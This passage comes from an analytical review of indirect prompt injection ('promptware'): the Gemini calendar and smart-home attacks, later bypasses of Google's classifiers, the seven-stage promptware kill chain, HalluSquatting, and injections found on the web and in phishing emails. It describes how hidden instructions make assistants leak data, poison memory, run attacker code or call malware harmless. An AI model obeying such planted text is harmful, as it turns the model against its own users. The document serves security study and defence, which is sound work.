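Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers online on 6 March 2025. In a statement for the paper, it acknowledged the research but described the techniques as "theoretical". That description is fair only in the sense that nobody was known to have used the attacks on a real victim, since the researchers had recorded them on video against Google's own products. In the longer version of the statement, Google credited the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

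Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) describes five layers of defence on top of the training that makes the model more resistant. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before the model answers. Reminders placed around the content are meant to keep the model on the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links, asks the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting a calendar event, and notifies users when it has blocked an attack. Google was still rolling out the classifiers when it published this description. Nassi and colleagues write that these defences either weren't in place during their study or did not work.

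Before the August publication, Google reran the original prompts along with many variations and reported that its defences held, but it gave no figures. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* quotes Andy Wen, a security product director at Google Workspace, as expecting the problem to "be with us for a while". The same article calls indirect injection attacks "exceedingly rare". This is compatible with the study's "very likely", since few people may attempt an attack even if it is easy.

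### Later attacks on Google's defences

Two groups have since got past the improved defences. In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack through calendar invitations. It could expose private meeting data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said it worked despite the protections Google had added after the 2025 study. It got past them because its instructions looked harmless, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Google has since blocked the attack.

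Yair found the other bypass, described in SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). Notifications from messaging apps could carry hostile instructions to Gemini's voice assistant on Android. The attack could again control smart-home devices and start a Zoom call, even though Google had added confirmation checks to prevent this. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it also altered Gemini's long-term memory, which the calendar attacks had never done. In Yair's demonstration, Gemini saved a false name for the user, which then appeared on other devices using the same account.

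SafeBreach reported this attack to Google on 17 August 2025, the same month the original study came out. Google confirmed on 14 November that improved classifiers had stopped it, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used it outside the research.

Gavish (2026), writing on behalf of Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google now generates variants of each newly discovered attack, retrains its classifiers on them and simulates attacks with and without each defence. Gavish reports that the success rate of attacks has fallen but doesn't say by how much.

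Yair's bypass offers some evidence about whether the 2025 study was right about what an attacker would need, though it is not a direct test, because Google's defences differed from the five that the study proposed. The study had assumed a cluster of GPUs and detailed knowledge of the defences. Yair used black-box testing, without access to Google's code, and the attack arrived as an ordinary message. Even if it took an expert several months to prepare and needed an unusual response from the user, the study's scale would give it 3 for equipment, 1 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 0 for time and 1 for interaction. The average of 1.67 is rated "moderately likely", which on the study's matrix makes the Zoom stream a high risk until Google's fix in November 2025.

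## The seven-stage model of 2026 and the use of the term by others

A kill chain describes an attack as a sequence of stages, each of which a defender can try to block. The defence company Lockheed Martin published the best-known example, the Cyber Kill Chain, in 2011. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Nassi and colleagues adapt the idea to attacks on LLM-powered applications and treat prompt injection as only the first stage.

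When Nassi and colleagues posted the paper on 14 January 2026, the chain had five stages. By the revised version of 10 February, which Elad Feldman co-wrote, it had seven. They added reconnaissance, and made command and control a separate stage instead of an advanced form of persistence.

The revision also changed which attacks count as complete. In January, they wrote that several studies had already demonstrated the whole chain, including the Gemini calendar attack and the worm Morris II. Under the revised model, those two attacks cover five of the seven stages, and no attack in the paper's survey covers more.

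### The seven stages

1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text enters the model's input through prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation.** A jailbreak gets the model to do things it would otherwise refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The prompt makes the model work out which data, tools and connected services it can reach.
4. **Persistence.** The instructions stay in the assistant's memory or in a data store that it searches, so they can take effect again later.
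5. **Command and control (C2).** The application repeatedly fetches new instructions from the internet, which lets the attacker change the attack after it has begun.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other users, devices or applications.
7. **Actions on objective.** The application does the harm that the attacker wanted, such as stealing data or transferring money.

Persistence can be weak or strong. Instructions in an old email take effect only if the application retrieves that email, which becomes less likely as newer messages arrive. Persistence is stronger when the instructions are in an assistant's saved memory, because they then enter every conversation. Johann Rehberger demonstrated the stronger form in 2024 with a shared Google document that made ChatGPT save an attacker's instructions.

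Promptware can move laterally in three ways. It can copy itself into outgoing messages, as Morris II did, use an assistant's permissions over other applications, as the Zoom attack on Gemini did, or travel through an organisation's ordinary data flows. AgentFlayer, which the security company Zenity described in 2025, used the third way. A hostile customer support ticket passed automatically into Jira, which developers use to track their work. When a developer asked the coding assistant Cursor to summarise open tickets, Cursor searched for credentials and sent them to the attacker. It needed no approval because the developer had switched on automatic execution.

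An attacker can skip most of the stages, and only initial access and some harmful action seem essential. Privilege escalation is unnecessary if the model would carry out the request anyway, and a one-time data theft needs neither persistence nor lateral movement. In a February 2026 essay for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Nassi and colleagues add that C2 is "not strictly required".

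In a conventional intrusion, reconnaissance usually comes first because the attacker studies the target from outside before choosing a way in. In the promptware model, it comes third because the victim's own language model does the reconnaissance. The language model has access to information about the application's tools and data, but it can't use this information for the attacker until it has received the hostile prompt and will comply with it. The APwT, the 2024 attack on a shop chatbot, worked this way.

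The seven stages leave out the research that attackers may need to do beforehand. To cause the 2024 email loop, for example, an attacker had to learn the application's prompts before writing the email.

### The survey of 36 cases

Nassi and colleagues apply the model to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The averages below follow from their counts:

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Five stages | Average number of stages |
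| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3 | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 6 | 3.95 |

They conclude that attacks have developed from two or three stages into campaigns that routinely have four or more. But most of the increase comes between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three cases. After that, the average rises by only a fifth of a stage. If two more of the 2024 attacks had reached four stages, the share with four or more that year would have been 75%, higher than the latest figure.

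Nassi and colleagues put the number of attacks with four or more stages at 21 in the paper's abstract and 15 in the introduction, but their table adds up to 22. The 15 matches the count for 2025–26 alone.

Lateral movement rose more steadily, from none of the three cases in 2023 to three of 12 in 2024 and eight of 21 in 2025–26. This fits the authors' explanation that applications have gained more permissions and connections. For example, an attack can't spread from a calendar to a video call unless one assistant has access to both.

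Only two attacks achieved C2 through prompts alone. In October 2024, Rehberger's ChatGPT ZombAI stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made the chatbot fetch new commands from GitHub pages. In January 2026, the Reprompt attack made Microsoft Copilot keep requesting new prompts from the attacker's server, but only during that session. Other attackers gained remote control by using a prompt to run code and then installing conventional malware. The survey does not count these cases as C2 because the attackers used the language model only to gain initial access.

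The evidence for reconnaissance is even weaker. In the survey, it appears only in the APwT, which Nassi co-wrote, and there the language model made up most of the sensitive data in its output. Nassi also co-wrote three of the nine studies with five stages. The same small group designed the seven-stage model, chose the cases and decided which stages each one reached, although this doesn't make the demonstrations invalid.

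Those decisions could easily have gone another way. Nassi and colleagues count the Gemini calendar attack as persistent because the invitation stays in the calendar. If they applied that rule consistently, almost any attack that arrives by email would count as persistent. They also changed their coding of one attack within a month. In January, they credited Agentic ProbLLMs, an attack on Claude's computer-use feature, with all five stages of the original model, but in February they removed persistence and counted four.

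Privilege escalation is similarly hard to code. The last six attacks in the survey all have the label "control bypass" for this stage, which doesn't show whether the model did something it was trained to refuse. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) divides what people call privilege escalation into alignment bypass, where the attacker overcomes a refusal, and capability abuse, where an agent uses permissions it already has on the attacker's behalf. McHugh puts EchoLeak, a 2025 attack that stole data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, mainly under capability abuse. Under the kill chain's own definition, capability abuse alone would not be an escalation, so a strict count would give some attacks one stage fewer.

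Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have reasons to publish attacks more elaborate than earlier ones. The survey therefore shows that longer attacks are possible, often against commercial products, but it can't show that attackers in general are using them. Matsuoka's separate rule that evidence for each link in an attack path is not evidence that anyone has completed the whole path also applies here, because researchers have demonstrated each of the seven stages somewhere but never all seven in one attack.

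Nassi and colleagues allow for some of this. They expect attackers to skip or merge stages, and they offer the model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". It works well for that purpose. For example, asking whether an assistant can write to its own memory helps a developer whether an attack would have four stages or five. The statistics are less reliable because they depend on the stage boundaries, which Nassi and colleagues describe as loose.

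### Defending the later stages

Nassi and colleagues advise defenders to assume that initial access will occur and to break the chain afterwards. Several imperfect defences can together provide strong protection. For example, if a filter stops 90% of injections and an approval step independently stops 80% of the harmful actions that get past it, only 2% of attacks succeed.

Wording that gets past a filter built on a language model might also get past a second model that reviews the agent's actions, so the two defenses may not fail independently. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge this risk for systems in which several agents must agree before the system acts.

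The argument also depends on which stage a defender blocks, because blocking a stage stops only the attacks that need it. In the survey, 14 of the 36 attacks used three stages or fewer. Most of these probably consisted of an injection, a bypass and the harm, so protecting the assistant's memory would not have stopped them. Restrictions on harmful actions apply to every attack, so limiting what a model can do, as David C advises, remains the most general defence.

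In the revised paper, Nassi and colleagues review 21 classes of defence and conclude that researchers have concentrated on initial access and privilege escalation. They find only three classes for lateral movement, three for C2 and none for reconnaissance.

Their figures only partly support this. They describe eight classes for the first two stages together and seven for actions on objective alone. The imbalance is clearer in their summary table of cited research, which lists 19 works on defences against privilege escalation, compared with six for actions on objective and three for lateral movement.

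Nassi and colleagues also find that strong prevention makes applications less useful. They rate defences that handle instructions and untrusted data separately, such as CaMeL, as true prevention, but also as hard to deploy and restrictive for users. They give the same ratings to sandboxing, which runs an agent's actions in an isolated environment. Marking untrusted text in the prompt is easy to deploy and doesn't restrict users, but it only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

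Kodem, a security vendor, calls the paper "an important course correction" in its blog post *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, but objects that Nassi and colleagues rely too heavily on the comparison with malware and don't specify the architectural controls that would prevent harm. The post lists three authors for the paper, so it probably concerns the January version, which had no review of defences. The February version's review largely answers the second objection, though it surveys controls without setting out a complete design.

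### Who uses the term

Much of the early publicity came from the authors. They summarised the paper in an essay for Lawfare, which also appeared on Schneier's blog. The Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain* (2026) is a short notice from the Harvard research centre where Schneier is an affiliate. SC Media's *Promptware kill chain* is a news summary based on Schneier's blog. These publications introduced the term to lawyers, policymakers and security staff, but they are not independent endorsements.

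The word also appears in later work by the same group. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, use "promptware" in both the title and the text. Nassi, Bitton and Feldman are among the co-authors. Their attack, called HalluSquatting, exploits the tendency of models to invent names:

1. The attacker asks models to download a popular code repository and notes which wrong addresses they produce.
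2. The attacker registers one of these addresses and puts hostile instructions there.
3. A user asks a coding assistant for the repository by name. The assistant guesses the wrong owner and downloads the attacker's version.
4. The assistant reads the instructions and may run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

The attacker doesn't need to send anything to a particular victim. The models that Spira and colleagues tested gave the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular repositories. In complete trials, the attacks succeeded 20% to 65% of the time against coding assistants, with 20 attempts per setup. They succeeded 40% to 100% of the time, over 10 attempts each, against OpenClaw and similar personal assistants, which can install add-ons called skills.

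These measurements are better than those from the 2024 demonstrations. They show how an attacker could infect individual machines, but not that anyone has built a botnet, a network of infected machines under one attacker's control. The attack also fits the kill chain imperfectly. It starts with reconnaissance before entry, a step the model leaves out, and a botnet built this way would use conventional remote-control software instead of C2 through prompts.

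Other writers have begun to use the term. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* calls attacks through emails and messages "promptware attacks" in its own account of the research. Matsuoka, who works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN and has no evident connection to the group, lists "promptware" as a keyword. But Matsuoka's classification keeps the older term too, pairing "self-replicating promptware" with indirect prompt injection.

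Most of the field, including the NCSC and OpenAI, still uses the term "prompt injection". Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *SoK* that OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, has ranked prompt injection first for LLM applications in every edition since 2023. Damianakis and Psounis cite the kill chain as one of more than a dozen competing taxonomies, and they prefer to classify attacks by how the hostile text works on the model. They treat its route into the application and the attacker's goal as separate questions, so a technique keeps the same name whatever the attacker uses it to do.

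McHugh's paper suggests that the stages may spread more easily than the word "promptware". McHugh works at Preamble, a company that reported the vulnerability to OpenAI in May 2022 and called it "command injection". McHugh uses "prompt injection" throughout the paper but repeatedly cites the kill chain for its account of persistence, C2 and jailbreaking. In McHugh's view, the kill chain describes how an operation develops over time, but analysts also need a way to describe the parts of the prompt itself.

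Other names are also in use. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses "agentic prompt attack" for an attack whose effects spread through an agent's tools or its repeated calls to the model. The term covers much of what promptware does without referring to malware. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) borrows the name of a specific type of malware, adware, for hidden instructions that influence an AI agent.

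### Attacks outside the laboratory

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues forecast that promptware attacks would become more common within a decade. Two years later, hostile prompts are in circulation, but most of the documented examples are much simpler than the attacks in the survey.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two internet-scanning services. They confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions. In the main web collection, these appeared on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in every million addresses. Website operators had placed about 80% of them on their own sites, and many were meant to protect content from AI systems or expose automated visitors. One common template is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Few of these instructions would meet the 2026 definition of promptware,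 which requires an intent to trigger malicious activity.

They also tested the instructions on 13 models summarising web pages. At most 8% of attempts worked when the models received plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. The much higher rates for HalluSquatting are consistent with these results, because Spira and colleagues designed their prompts for particular applications, while most of the web prompts were crude copies of a few templates. The search probably missed subtler attacks, since it relied on known phrases such as requests to ignore earlier instructions.

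Malicious use appears to be growing. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google measurement showing that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents through prompt injection. McHugh describes a sample of ordinary malware, found in the wild, that was disguised with a prompt instructing an AI security analyst to declare it harmless.

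Financial losses are harder to attribute to promptware. Nassi and colleagues cite AiXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent that transferred about $105,000 to an attacker in early 2025. The theft was possible because the agent had authority to move money, but the attacker had queued the commands after logging in to its dashboard without authorisation. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a hostile email or web page could have caused the same transfer.

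Phishing emails with instructions for AI assistants are a closer match. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed that October. The email contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. If the reader overlooked the email, the hidden text could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false request to change a supplier's payment details.

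Barracuda didn't report how many people had received the phishing emails or how often an assistant followed the instructions in them. The attack needs no lateral movement, C2 or access to tools, because its immediate result is a misleading summary. The victim still has to open the attachment or send the money. The attack most resembles the short-term context poisoning in the Gemini study.
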